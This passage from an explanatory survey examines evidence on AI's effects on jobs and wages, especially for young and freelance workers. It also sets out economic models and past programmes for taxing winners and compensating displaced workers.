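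Early reports suggest that layoffs linked to AI resemble earlier ones. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and that finding a job takes them about five weeks longer. Younger workers instead struggle to get hired at all.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first reported in August 2025 that employment was falling among young Americans in the jobs most exposed to generative AI. Their 2026 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended the data to June 2026. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, and sorted occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

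After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore ended up with about 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others. About half of that gap is a fall in employment, and the rest is growth they missed.

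Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4%. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs. Younger workers' employment fell most where people use AI to do a task rather than to help them with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this difference in use from requests to Anthropic's model Claude.

Firms hired fewer young people but did not let more go, so most of the young people who already had these jobs did not lose them to AI. The possible losers are people who would otherwise have been hired.

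### Chatbot users in Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported a more reassuring result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations from software development to teaching, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They revised the paper in 2026 as *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

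One study compared workers who used chatbots with workers in the same occupation who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By the end of 2024, the two groups' earnings and hours had not diverged, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Daily users' earnings and hours had not diverged either, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut jobs.

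When Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers directly, 97.7% of chatbot users and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, which suggests that the near-zero average does not hide many individual losses. Some users may have gained. The earnings of those who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, although people often change occupation for a better-paid job.

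### Why the two studies differ

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Denmark |
| Who they compare | Young people in more and less exposed occupations | Users and non-users of chatbots in the same occupation, and their workplaces |
| Last data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Main result | Young people's employment 19% below its expected level in exposed jobs | No effect above 2% on average pay or hours |

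The results conflict less than they seem to. Denmark also had fewer early-career workers in several exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces using AI did not account for most of the fall. The share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and chatbot adoption could explain at most about 0.14 points of that.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Suppose five of ten firms that employ translators adopt AI. The other five lose customers to the adopters, or stop hiring because they expect to adopt AI soon, so all ten hire fewer graduates. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would show no effect, while comparing translators with plumbers would show a large one. But the comparison with plumbers would show the same gap if high interest rates, rather than AI, had reduced the hiring of translators.

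Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that effects on non-adopters are large, because almost no non-users reported a change in earnings and the 11 occupations' share of the country's total pay stayed stable. This is good evidence about people who had jobs, but weaker evidence about people still looking for their first one.

The later American data also cover a period when firms began using AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found that American firms more exposed to agents later advertised fewer jobs than other firms, and that the difference was mostly in junior posts. Exposure to AI use in general made no clear difference. The later dates can't be the whole explanation, though, because the payroll data already showed an average gap of about 13% between the most and least exposed fifths in 2024.

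### Interest rates, education and other explanations

Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the first version of the American study attributed an ordinary downturn to AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their evidence still needs to be addressed. Job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Nearly half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when few firms could have reorganised their work around AI.

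They also point out that looking only at a narrow age group exaggerates the effect of any hiring freeze. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where nobody is hired or laid off for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because one year's worth of workers turns 26 and nobody replaces the youngest. The older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

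In the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. These results are good evidence against interest rates as the explanation for the later years, but they don't show that AI caused the early fall. Frank, Sabet and colleagues also found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that the decline started too early for ChatGPT to explain all of it.

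It is harder to know whether to adjust for education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues took account of how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points. We can't tell from the data whether this adjustment corrects a mistake, because the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or hides part of AI's effect, because AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university.

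The gap was also smaller in a large Census Bureau survey covering 2022 to 2024 than in ADP's records. It was only about 2 percentage points and could have been zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services, and differed mainly in education, health and public administration. An October 2026 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). National surveys cover far fewer people than ADP's records, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that this limits what they can show about particular groups.

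Much larger government records support the American finding. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) used them to compare industries within states. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, but was stable in less exposed ones. Interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in Britain.

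Tucker's 12% is an absolute fall in young people's jobs in those industries, whereas *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found only a relative fall. The study used records from 41 countries to examine foreign branches of companies that adopted AI. The junior share of staff fell, but mainly because the branches employed more senior people. If a branch with 50 juniors and 50 seniors hires 10 more seniors, the junior share falls from 50% to about 45% without any junior losing a job.

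AI probably caused part of the fall in hiring of young people in the United States. Interest rates and the pandemic don't easily explain why the gap kept growing into 2026 or why it was widest where AI does tasks outright. But 19% is too high an estimate of AI's effect on the whole country, because the gap is smaller in national data and some of it has other causes.

### Freelancers and low-paid workers

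Freelancers provide more direct evidence of individual losses, because clients can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Elsewhere, demand for freelance writing and translation also dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. A translator with no programming experience couldn't easily switch to that work.

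Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, estimated that firms replacing labour with AI got the work done for 4–5% of what the labour had cost. A firm that used to pay a freelancer $1,000 and now pays $50 for AI could give the freelancer $500 and still be $450 better off. But the firm has no obligation to do so, and the freelancer usually never learns why the orders stopped.

Other workers may lose because their pay rises more slowly. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations that use AI heavily, and by more among the lowest earners, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment company. Their result doesn't by itself show that anyone's pay fell, but if AI causes a worker's real pay to rise by 1% instead of 2%, that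 worker is worse off than without AI.

Other researchers have found gains in the same parts of the economy. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis in which employment and total pay rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI replaced workers more directly. This looks like the three-group example, in which the total rises but one group loses.

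### American layoffs and hiring in late 2026

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The economists see AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

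The count depends on what employers choose to announce. It leaves out firms that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, which is how most of the adjustment in the payroll data happened. It may also include layoffs that had little to do with AI, since a company may prefer to tell investors that layoffs are due to new technology rather than weak sales.

The monthly figures are another reason for caution. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 of the planned job cuts that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded in May 2026, but for only 1,265 in October. AI's real effect on jobs is unlikely to have fallen thirtyfold in five months.

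Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff figure counts announcements, while the construction figure estimates jobs that exist at one time and will end when the buildings are finished. Even if the figures were comparable, new work for an electrician in Louisiana would not compensate a graphic designer laid off in Chicago.

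The wider labour market is weak, but AI is only one possible reason. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) names a low hiring rate across the economy as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. In a study reported by Higher Ed Dive, the economists Rodgers and Kassens attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills.

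Larger losses may still come. Only a quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, according to Goldman's reading of Census Bureau data. Goldman's economists think AI could displace one worker in 11, and that most of the layoffs probably won't happen until a recession, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. They don't expect a larger impact until after 2027, according to Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. If they are right about recessions, each worker laid off then might lose about twice as much in earnings as in a good year, based on Davis and von Wachter's figures.

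### Countries that export cheap labour

Automation in rich countries can also hurt people in poorer countries, even if they never compete with a machine at home. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explained how in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Many poorer countries depend on exporting labour-intensive goods and services. If machines elsewhere can do the same work, the price of those exports falls relative to the price of imports, which economists call a worsening of the terms of trade.

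Suppose a country sells shirts and buys medicine, and a course of treatment costs as much as 10 shirts. If robots abroad halve the price of shirts, the same treatment costs 20 shirts. The country as a whole can become poorer, in which case any winners there couldn't fully compensate the losers. The automation could still pass the Kaldor–Hicks test worldwide, because people abroad who buy cheap shirts might gain more than the country loses. But compensation would have to come from abroad, and no government can tax the winners in another country.

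This argument is mainly theoretical, but there is some evidence from Mexico. Marius Faber, in *Robots and Reshoring* (2020), compared Mexican areas between 1990 and 2015 and found that employment suffered where local exports competed most with work that American robots could do. AI could have a similar effect on service exports. *AI and services-led growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023) points out that India was a pioneer of growth based on services rather than factories. Much of this service work is programming, customer support and office tasks.

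Researchers writing for eTrade for all, a UN-led trade initiative, are less worried about the near future. They looked at 25 countries with 3.5 billion people and concluded that AI will affect jobs more gradually in poorer countries, particularly the poorest, where fewer people do work that AI could perform. But they measured only how far AI could do people's own jobs. A farming family that depends on money from a daughter in a call centre could lose much of its income even though AI can't farm.

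Poor countries may also gain more than rich ones from some uses of AI. A village without a doctor gets more from a good medical chatbot than a city with a hospital does. Whether such gains outweigh the loss of exports will differ between countries, and no study has measured both.

### Lower prices and free services

Studies that compare groups of workers miss any gain that everybody shares. If AI makes legal advice cheaper for both translators and plumbers, the gap between their incomes doesn't change. These gains can be large. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value their innovations created since 1948, with most of the rest going to customers through lower prices.

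If a replaced worker's income falls from 40 to 30, the prices of everything she buys would have to fall by a quarter to make up for the loss. The power loom made cloth much cheaper, but handloom weavers spent most of their income on food, which the loom did not make cheaper. Similarly, AI might make software and advice almost free long before it lowers rents.

Free services don't appear in income statistics. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans in 2025 how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average among users was $98, or nearly $1,200 a year. The total for all American users was about $97 billion a year, far more than AI companies were earning from them.

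That is a substantial benefit, but it would offset only about an eighth of a $10,000 loss. The average also hides large differences, since a few enthusiasts can raise it a lot. Like Rosa's compensating variation, it measures what people would demand, not what they would pay. A worker who would want $1,200 to go without a chatbot can't spend that value on rent.

### People who were never hired

The hardest losers to identify are the young people whom firms would have hired without AI. Suppose a firm that used to hire ten graduates a year now hires six. Its payroll records show the drop, but nobody, including the firm, knows which four of this year's unsuccessful applicants would have got the other jobs. So nobody can check whether each of them found an equally good job elsewhere or is, say, working in a café.

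Past recessions give some idea of what new graduates could lose from automation. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap took around ten years to close. If AI permanently removes the junior jobs where people learn a profession, the loss could last longer, because the Canadian graduates' earnings recovered through moves to better employers.

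Measuring losses will also become harder as AI spreads. Every comparison so far has relied on workers, firms or places that the technology affected less. If AI changes nearly all work at once, no such group will exist. Researchers could still see whether wages rise or fall, but they couldn't easily tell what wages would have been without AI.

No past case shows what would happen if machines could do every job. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators became typists and waitresses, because offices and restaurants still needed people. German factory workers took on new tasks that the robots couldn't do. If AI and robots could also do the new jobs more cheaply than people, workers couldn't move into other work as these workers did. Whether they would still be better off would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed and shared the income.

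## When taxes and transfers can make everyone gain from AI

Suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour. With 100 units of buildings and equipment, 100 workers produce 100 units of output, half of which goes to them and half to the owners of the capital. Adding 44 machines, each of which does exactly what one worker does, raises labour to 144 and output to 120. But wages fall because the workers now share the buildings and equipment with the machines.

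| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 | 41.7 |
| Owners of the buildings and equipment | 50 | 60 |
| Owners of the machines | 0 | 18.3 |
| Total | 100 | 120 |

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) calls this worker-replacing progress. It shows that when one machine is added, the machine earns what it adds to output, and the owners of other capital gain exactly what workers lose. When 44 are added at once, these owners gain more than workers lose, 10 compared with 8.3. This holds even if building and running the machines costs all of the 18.3 they earn.

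The building owners did nothing to earn the extra 10. A government could tax 8.3 of it and give that to the workers, who would then be as well off as before, while the owners would still be ahead. The tax would not discourage anyone from constructing those buildings, because they already exist. In practice, officials would have to distinguish old buildings from new ones, and investors who expected another such tax might build less.

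In the long run, people will put up more buildings, and wages can recover. But nobody can produce more land. If land or another fixed resource limits growth, its owners eventually receive the gains and real wages fall. Land is also the easiest thing to tax, because taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that even AI that fully replaces human labour could leave everyone better off if governments can tax such resources.

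### Free transfers, costly transfers and no transfers

If markets work well and moving income between people costs nothing, any technology that increases what an economy can produce can make everyone better off. Whether everyone actually gains depends on the government. Without transfers, the workers in the table lose 8.3, and Korinek and Stiglitz consider it rational for workers in that position to oppose the technology, as the Luddites did.

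Real transfers have costs, since taxes can lead people to work or invest less. In the three-group example from earlier sections, the winners gain 66 for every replaced worker who loses 10. They can afford full compensation as long as each dollar that reaches a replaced worker costs them less than $6.60. If the winners had gained only 12 per replaced worker, any cost above $1.20 per dollar would make full compensation impossible. The release would still pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, which ignores the cost of transfers.

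Transfers sometimes can't make everyone better off, even when they cost nothing to carry out. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that better farming methods helped cause the Great Depression. Food prices collapsed, and farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities, where the new jobs should have been. They also stopped buying what the cities made, so urban workers lost too. On this account, the economy had better technology but produced less, so there was no gain to share. Korinek and Stiglitz don't claim that AI will do the same.

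They also see compensation as a replacement for the kind of insurance Mukoyama modelled, which would now have the winners from AI paying the losers. Nobody could buy that insurance early enough to get it cheaply, because nobody could write a contract about AI before someone had described it. An ideal market would have produced similar payments, which answers the objection that such transfers interfere with free markets.

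### Why the government can't simply pay each loser

A lump-sum transfer doesn't weaken the incentive to work, because its size doesn't depend on anything the recipient can change. But to compensate people this way, the government would have to know how much each person had lost because of AI, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

The government can observe people's incomes, but people can change how much they earn. Suppose three people each earn $30,000. One is a translator who earned $40,000 before AI, one is a gardener who has always earned $30,000, and one is an engineer who could earn $200,000 but works only a few weeks a year. Paying $10,000 to everyone who earns $30,000 would make up the translator's loss, but it would also give money to the gardener and the engineer, and encourage other engineers to work less.

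This problem is central to *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017), which points out that highly paid workers, such as engineers, can earn a routine worker's income in a few hours. The government therefore has to keep support for routine workers low enough that engineers still prefer to work full time.

Payments based on old tax records would come closer to a lump sum, because nobody can change what they earned before the release. But the records don't show why a translator's income fell afterwards, and the translator might have planned to work less anyway. The records also leave out young people whom firms would have hired without AI. And if workers expect such payments in future, some will stay in threatened jobs to qualify.

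Korinek and Stiglitz accept that Pareto improvements will be very hard to find if the test is applied to every individual. They recommend applying it to groups large enough to matter politically or economically, preferably ones that policies can target, with a safety net for individuals who still lose. This is practical, but a group's average gain can hide losses among its members.

### A tax that rises and then falls

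Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out how large a tax would be needed as AI improves. Their model has three kinds of workers:

- Substitutable workers, such as translators and customer service staff, do work that AI can also do.
- Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build AI and are also useful elsewhere.
- Other workers, such as nurses and managers, neither compete with AI nor build it.

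While firms use both translators and translation software, a translator's wage has to equal the price of software that does the same work, because firms would otherwise switch to whichever was cheaper. The software's price depends on what it costs to build. As AI improves, each engineer can build more of it, so its price falls, and so does the translator's wage. The engineer's wage rises faster than total output, and the nurse's rises at the same rate as output. Jackson and Kanik leave nurses and similar workers out of their tax calculations because these workers gain without any help.

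The simplest case has equal numbers of substitutable and complementary workers. Only complementary workers build AI, and each kind of work has a share of one half in producing other goods. AI productivity, A, is the number of substitutable workers' jobs that the AI built by one complementary worker can do. At A = 1, AI is only just worth using and both groups earn 0.5. As A rises, the wages are:

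substitutable wage = 1/(2√A)

complementary wage = √A/2

For example, at A = 4 an engineer earns 1 and builds enough AI to do four translators' jobs. The AI for each job therefore costs 0.25, which is also what a translator earns.

To bring substitutable workers back to 0.5, the government has to tax complementary workers at this rate:

tax rate = (0.5 − 1/(2√A)) ÷ (√A/2) = (√A − 1)/A

| AI productivity | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Tax rate that restores the old wage | Tax rate that splits income equally |
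|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 18.8% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 9.0% | 49.5% |

The tax that restores the old wage peaks at 25%, when substitutable workers have lost half their pay. The required tax then falls, because these workers can't lose more than the 0.5 they started with, while complementary workers' pay keeps growing. A government that looked only at the distant future might think a 9% tax was enough, which would leave people well short of their old incomes for much of the transition.

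Restoring the old wage is also a modest aim. At A = 100, total income is five times what it was, but substitutable workers still have 0.5, while complementary workers keep 4.55 after tax. This is a Pareto improvement, although one group receives all the growth. For both groups to keep their original equal shares of income, the tax would have to keep rising towards 50%. So people may disagree about whether taxes should eventually fall because they disagree about whether the replaced workers are owed their old income or a share of the growth.

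When translators retrain as engineers, the ratio between engineers' and translators' wages stays at A until enough people have retrained to move the economy out of this phase. Engineers' pay falls, but so does the cost of building AI, and with it the pay of the remaining translators. Retraining still helps the people who move to the better-paid work.

If substitutable workers also help to build AI, for example by checking its output, the wages of those who stay eventually stop falling and rise with total output. But if AI can take over this work too, the gap keeps widening.

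### When one company owns the AI

A monopolist would charge more for AI and sell less of it. Translators' wages would then fall by less, but total output would be lower. Part of the gain would go to the company as profit, which looks like an obvious source of compensation.

Early on, however, the profit is too small to cover the workers' lost income. In the simple case above, at A = 2, the company's profit would be about 0.03, while substitutable workers would be 0.08 short of their old income. The profit would cover about three quarters of the shortfall at A = 4, and all of it only once A reached about 5.9.

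When AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, the company selling it makes few sales and little profit on each job. But the lower price reduces the pay of every worker the AI could replace, including those who keep their jobs. A government that planned to fund compensation only by taxing AI companies' profits would therefore be short of money when the losses began. Jackson and Kanik find that a tax on workers whose labor complements AI could still fund all of the compensation.

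In reality, much of the gain may go to people who own chips, power stations or land rather than to engineers. Jackson and Kanik say their tax on complementary workers should be read as a tax on income from anything scarce that goes into building AI.

### What depends on fixed working hours

In this model, everyone works the same amount whatever the tax. The tax results, including the exact rates in the table, depend on this assumption. If engineers never work less, a tax on their wages moves income without reducing the total, so any increase in total output is enough to compensate everyone. The link between wages and the price of AI doesn't depend on the assumption, because that link comes from firms' choice between people and software.

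In the simple case, complementary workers' gain is √A times substitutable workers' loss, so at A = 1.21 they gain only $1.10 for every dollar the others lose. By a rough calculation, if each dollar of compensation cost them $1.50 because the tax discouraged work, full compensation would be impossible until A reached 2.25. Compensation is therefore hardest to afford early on, when AI is barely better than the people it replaces.

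### When people change how much they work

Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2023), in *Generalized compensation principle*, drop the assumption of fixed working hours. They ask how a government could adjust an ordinary income tax after wages change so that everyone is exactly as well off as before. They call the wage change compensable if the government can do this without running a deficit.

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and her hourly wage falls by 1%. She loses $600 before tax and about $461 after it. If nobody else's wage changed, a tax cut of $461 would make up for her loss. The tax cut might lead her to work a little more or less, but that would hardly affect her well-being, because she had already chosen the hours that suited her best and a small move away from the best choice makes almost no difference. The change in hours does affect tax revenue, which falls if she earns less.

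The calculation is harder when wages respond to how much people work. If workers earning $60,000 get a large tax cut and those earning $55,000 get none, someone earning $58,000 can qualify for a larger cut by earning more. As people around $58,000 work more, the wage for their kind of work falls, so they lose even though the original change never affected them. They then need a tax cut too, which encourages people who earn slightly less to work more.

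Schulz and colleagues derive a formula that takes all these effects into account, as if the government kept correcting each new loss until none remained. The formula gives the worker on $60,000 a tax cut of less than $461, and it also gives tax cuts to people who earn less than her, even though their wages didn't fall at first. These cuts grow with income up to roughly her level, so nobody faces a sudden jump.

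They apply the formula to robots in the United States, using Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase between 1990 and 2007, affected wages. A worker who earned $9,500 a year lost about $72 and would receive a $70 tax cut. A worker who earned about $75,000 gained about $44 but would still receive a $58 tax cut, because the tax changes themselves would lower that worker's wage.

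The scheme would leave the government with a deficit of $145 per worker. About $47 of that would arise even without compensation, because lower wages bring in less tax. By their definition, then, the robots were not compensable. But their model includes only wages, not profits, and the wage estimates come from comparing places, so they miss gains that the whole country shares. The result therefore shows only that wage gains could not have paid for the losses. Taxes on the robots' owners might have covered the difference.

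The formula is also meant for small changes. In simulations of a fall in middle-class wages, it accounted for at least 95% of each person's loss when wages fell by 1%, at least 78% when they fell by 5%, and at least 53% when they fell by 10%. The replaced workers in the three-group example lose 25%, a larger fall than any of these.

An income tax also can't distinguish between people who earn the same but lose different amounts. A translator and a plumber might both have earned $60,000 before AI took a quarter of the translator's work. Schulz and colleagues note that the government could give separate tax cuts to particular industries, but only if people don't switch industries to get them.

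### Taxing the machines

Economists have usually advised governments to tax people's incomes and spending but not the equipment that firms use. The classic argument, made by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees in 1971, is that taxing equipment makes the economy produce less than it could, and that a government with enough other taxes can redistribute without taxing equipment. Their theorem requires a government that can tax different kinds of labour at different rates, but a real income tax charges a routine worker and a part-time engineer the same if they earn the same.

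Rebelo and colleagues show how a robot tax can help with this problem. They use "robots" to mean anything that replaces routine work and makes other work more productive, so the argument could cover software too. The tax leads firms to buy fewer robots, which raises routine workers' pay relative to engineers' pay. Engineers then have less reason to cut their hours to get the support meant for routine workers, so the government can make that support more generous. The government has to weigh this benefit against the output the economy loses by using fewer robots.

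Bill Gates proposed a robot tax for a different reason, to replace the tax revenue lost when automation eliminates jobs. That reason doesn't apply in Rebelo and colleagues' model, because automation raises output and total tax revenue.

The best robot tax in their model is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. It falls to zero once the routine workers who chose their jobs before automation have retired. Younger people can still choose what to train for, and generous support for routine workers would give them less reason to learn other skills. But each new government would be tempted to tax robots again to help the routine workers of its day. If people expect that, the promise to end the tax won't influence what they study.

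Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax on robots is small in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, using estimates of how robots affect wages across the income distribution. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, their best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They find that this tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality grows, and that technological progress is still welcome even when the government has only imperfect taxes.

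A 3.7% tax on a $100,000 robot raises $3,700, well short of the $10,000 a year a replaced worker loses. The main purpose of such a tax is to change wages, and most of the money for compensation would have to come from elsewhere.

A tax on profits can raise money but doesn't affect wages in this way. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains that if the government takes the same percentage of all profits, the number of robots that was most profitable for a firm before tax is still the most profitable after tax, so the firm automates just as much as before.

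AI might justify a more lasting tax than robots do. Rebelo and colleagues' robot tax ends because young people can train for work that robots don't do, but that reason disappears if AI leaves little such work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, conclude that governments should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual ones, which could happen once AI can do enough cognitive work. They build on an earlier model in which workers can't choose their skills and the best tax on equipment is highest in the long run.

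### When full compensation fails

Compensation can fail when the gains go to another country. Suppose a foreign company's AI replaces 1,000 translators in Portugal, who lose €10,000 each, or €10 million in total. Portuguese customers save €4 million, and the company earns €8 million, which it takes out of Portugal as royalties. The winners gain €12 million, enough to compensate the translators in full. But even if the Portuguese government taxed away all of its residents' gains, it would raise only €4 million.

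Portugal could also tax the royalties before they leave the country, but tax treaties commonly cap these taxes at between a few per cent and the mid-teens, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). At 10%, it would collect €0.8 million. A tax on the company's sales in Portugal could raise more, though the company might pass some of it on to customers. Otherwise, the money would have to come from abroad.

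Companies can also respond to a tax by moving their profits elsewhere. Suppose a government needs 30 to compensate its workers, and the AI companies there earn 100. A 30% tax raises enough if the companies keep reporting all their profits there, but only 15 if the tax leads them to report half elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz find that a tax on capital can make up for workers' losses only if the supply of capital doesn't respond too strongly to the tax.

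Some parts of the AI industry are easier to tax than others. Robots work in a known place, so a government can tax the income they produce there. It can also tax the income from data centres on its territory, though companies can build their next ones elsewhere. But *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that payments to an AI model's owner can move to another country regardless of where the servers are. A country with data centres may therefore still be unable to tax much of the profit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also separates computing hardware and robots from AI software, because taxes on them have different effects.

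Even when all the winners live in one country and can't leave, taxing them to compensate the losers may cost more than the total gain. This is most likely when that gain is small compared with the transfers needed. At A = 2 in Jackson and Kanik's simple case, total income is only 6% higher than at the start, but substitutable workers need a transfer worth nearly 14% of that income. An AI system that takes over many jobs and does them only slightly more cheaply would cause the same problem.

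## Compensation schemes: proposals and past results

Governments have often promised to compensate people who lose from economic change, especially when opening their markets to imports. To pass the Pareto test, a scheme has to give each loser at least as much as they lost. Most schemes fail because they pay too little, stop too soon or miss many of the losers.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The 1962 law that gave President Kennedy the power to cut tariffs also created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and extra unemployment benefits to Americans who lost their jobs to imports. To qualify, workers had to show that a tariff cut was the main cause of the rise in imports and that imports were the main cause of their layoff. The government approved no petitions until 1969.

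Congress loosened the programme's rules in 1974. Researchers disagree about how much the programme helped. In 2012, the research firm Mathematica reported that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year than similar people who claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. But workers who expected trouble finding a job may have been more likely to take part, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

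Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) avoids this problem by using the fact that some officials who investigated petitions were more lenient than others, and workers couldn't choose their official. It estimates that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years than they would have otherwise, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. This estimate is more convincing, but $50,000 makes up only half of a loss of $10,000 a year over the same period.

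Most people in the places that lost from trade got nothing from Trade Adjustment Assistance. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas with more and less exposure to Chinese imports in *The China Syndrome* (2013). For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, yearly wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers of all kinds rose by about $58 per person. Disability benefits accounted for about $8 of the $58, and Trade Adjustment Assistance for 23 cents. Comparing areas in this way leaves out gains that the whole country shared. But even if working-age adults had received all of the extra transfers, the money would have replaced less than a fifth of their lost wages.

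The programme never covered workers who lost their jobs to machines. Most service workers lost eligibility in 2021, and the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022.

### Wage insurance and cash payments

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. A replaced worker whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 would get $5,000 a year for two years. If she had ten years left until retirement, this would cover a tenth of her lost pay.

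Wage insurance does seem to get people back to work. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit, and found that those who qualified found jobs sooner and earned more in the long run. In its economic policy framework, the AI company Anthropic (2026) cites this work as evidence that the insurance pays for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. Anthropic also describes results from Canada and Germany as less encouraging. In the Canadian trial, the government offered to replace 75% of lost earnings for up to two years, and the offer raised full-time employment by only about 4 percentage points.

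The evidence on retraining is also mixed. Anthropic reports that traditional government courses have had inconsistent results, while shorter courses that train people for particular employers have raised incomes significantly.

Recent trials have tested unconditional cash payments. In the largest American trial, partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked a little over an hour less a week than a comparison group that got $50 a month. Their other income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, so they kept most of the benefit. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement then faded.

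Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, whether or not they found work. They worked about six days more in a year than other unemployed people and reported being more satisfied with their lives.

These trials are good evidence that most people don't stop working when they receive a modest income. They are weaker evidence about compensation, because researchers chose recipients because they were poor or unemployed, not because they had lost careers to machines. A payment of $12,000 a year would more than cover the replaced worker's loss, but the American payments ended after three years.

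### Losers who were able to insist on payment

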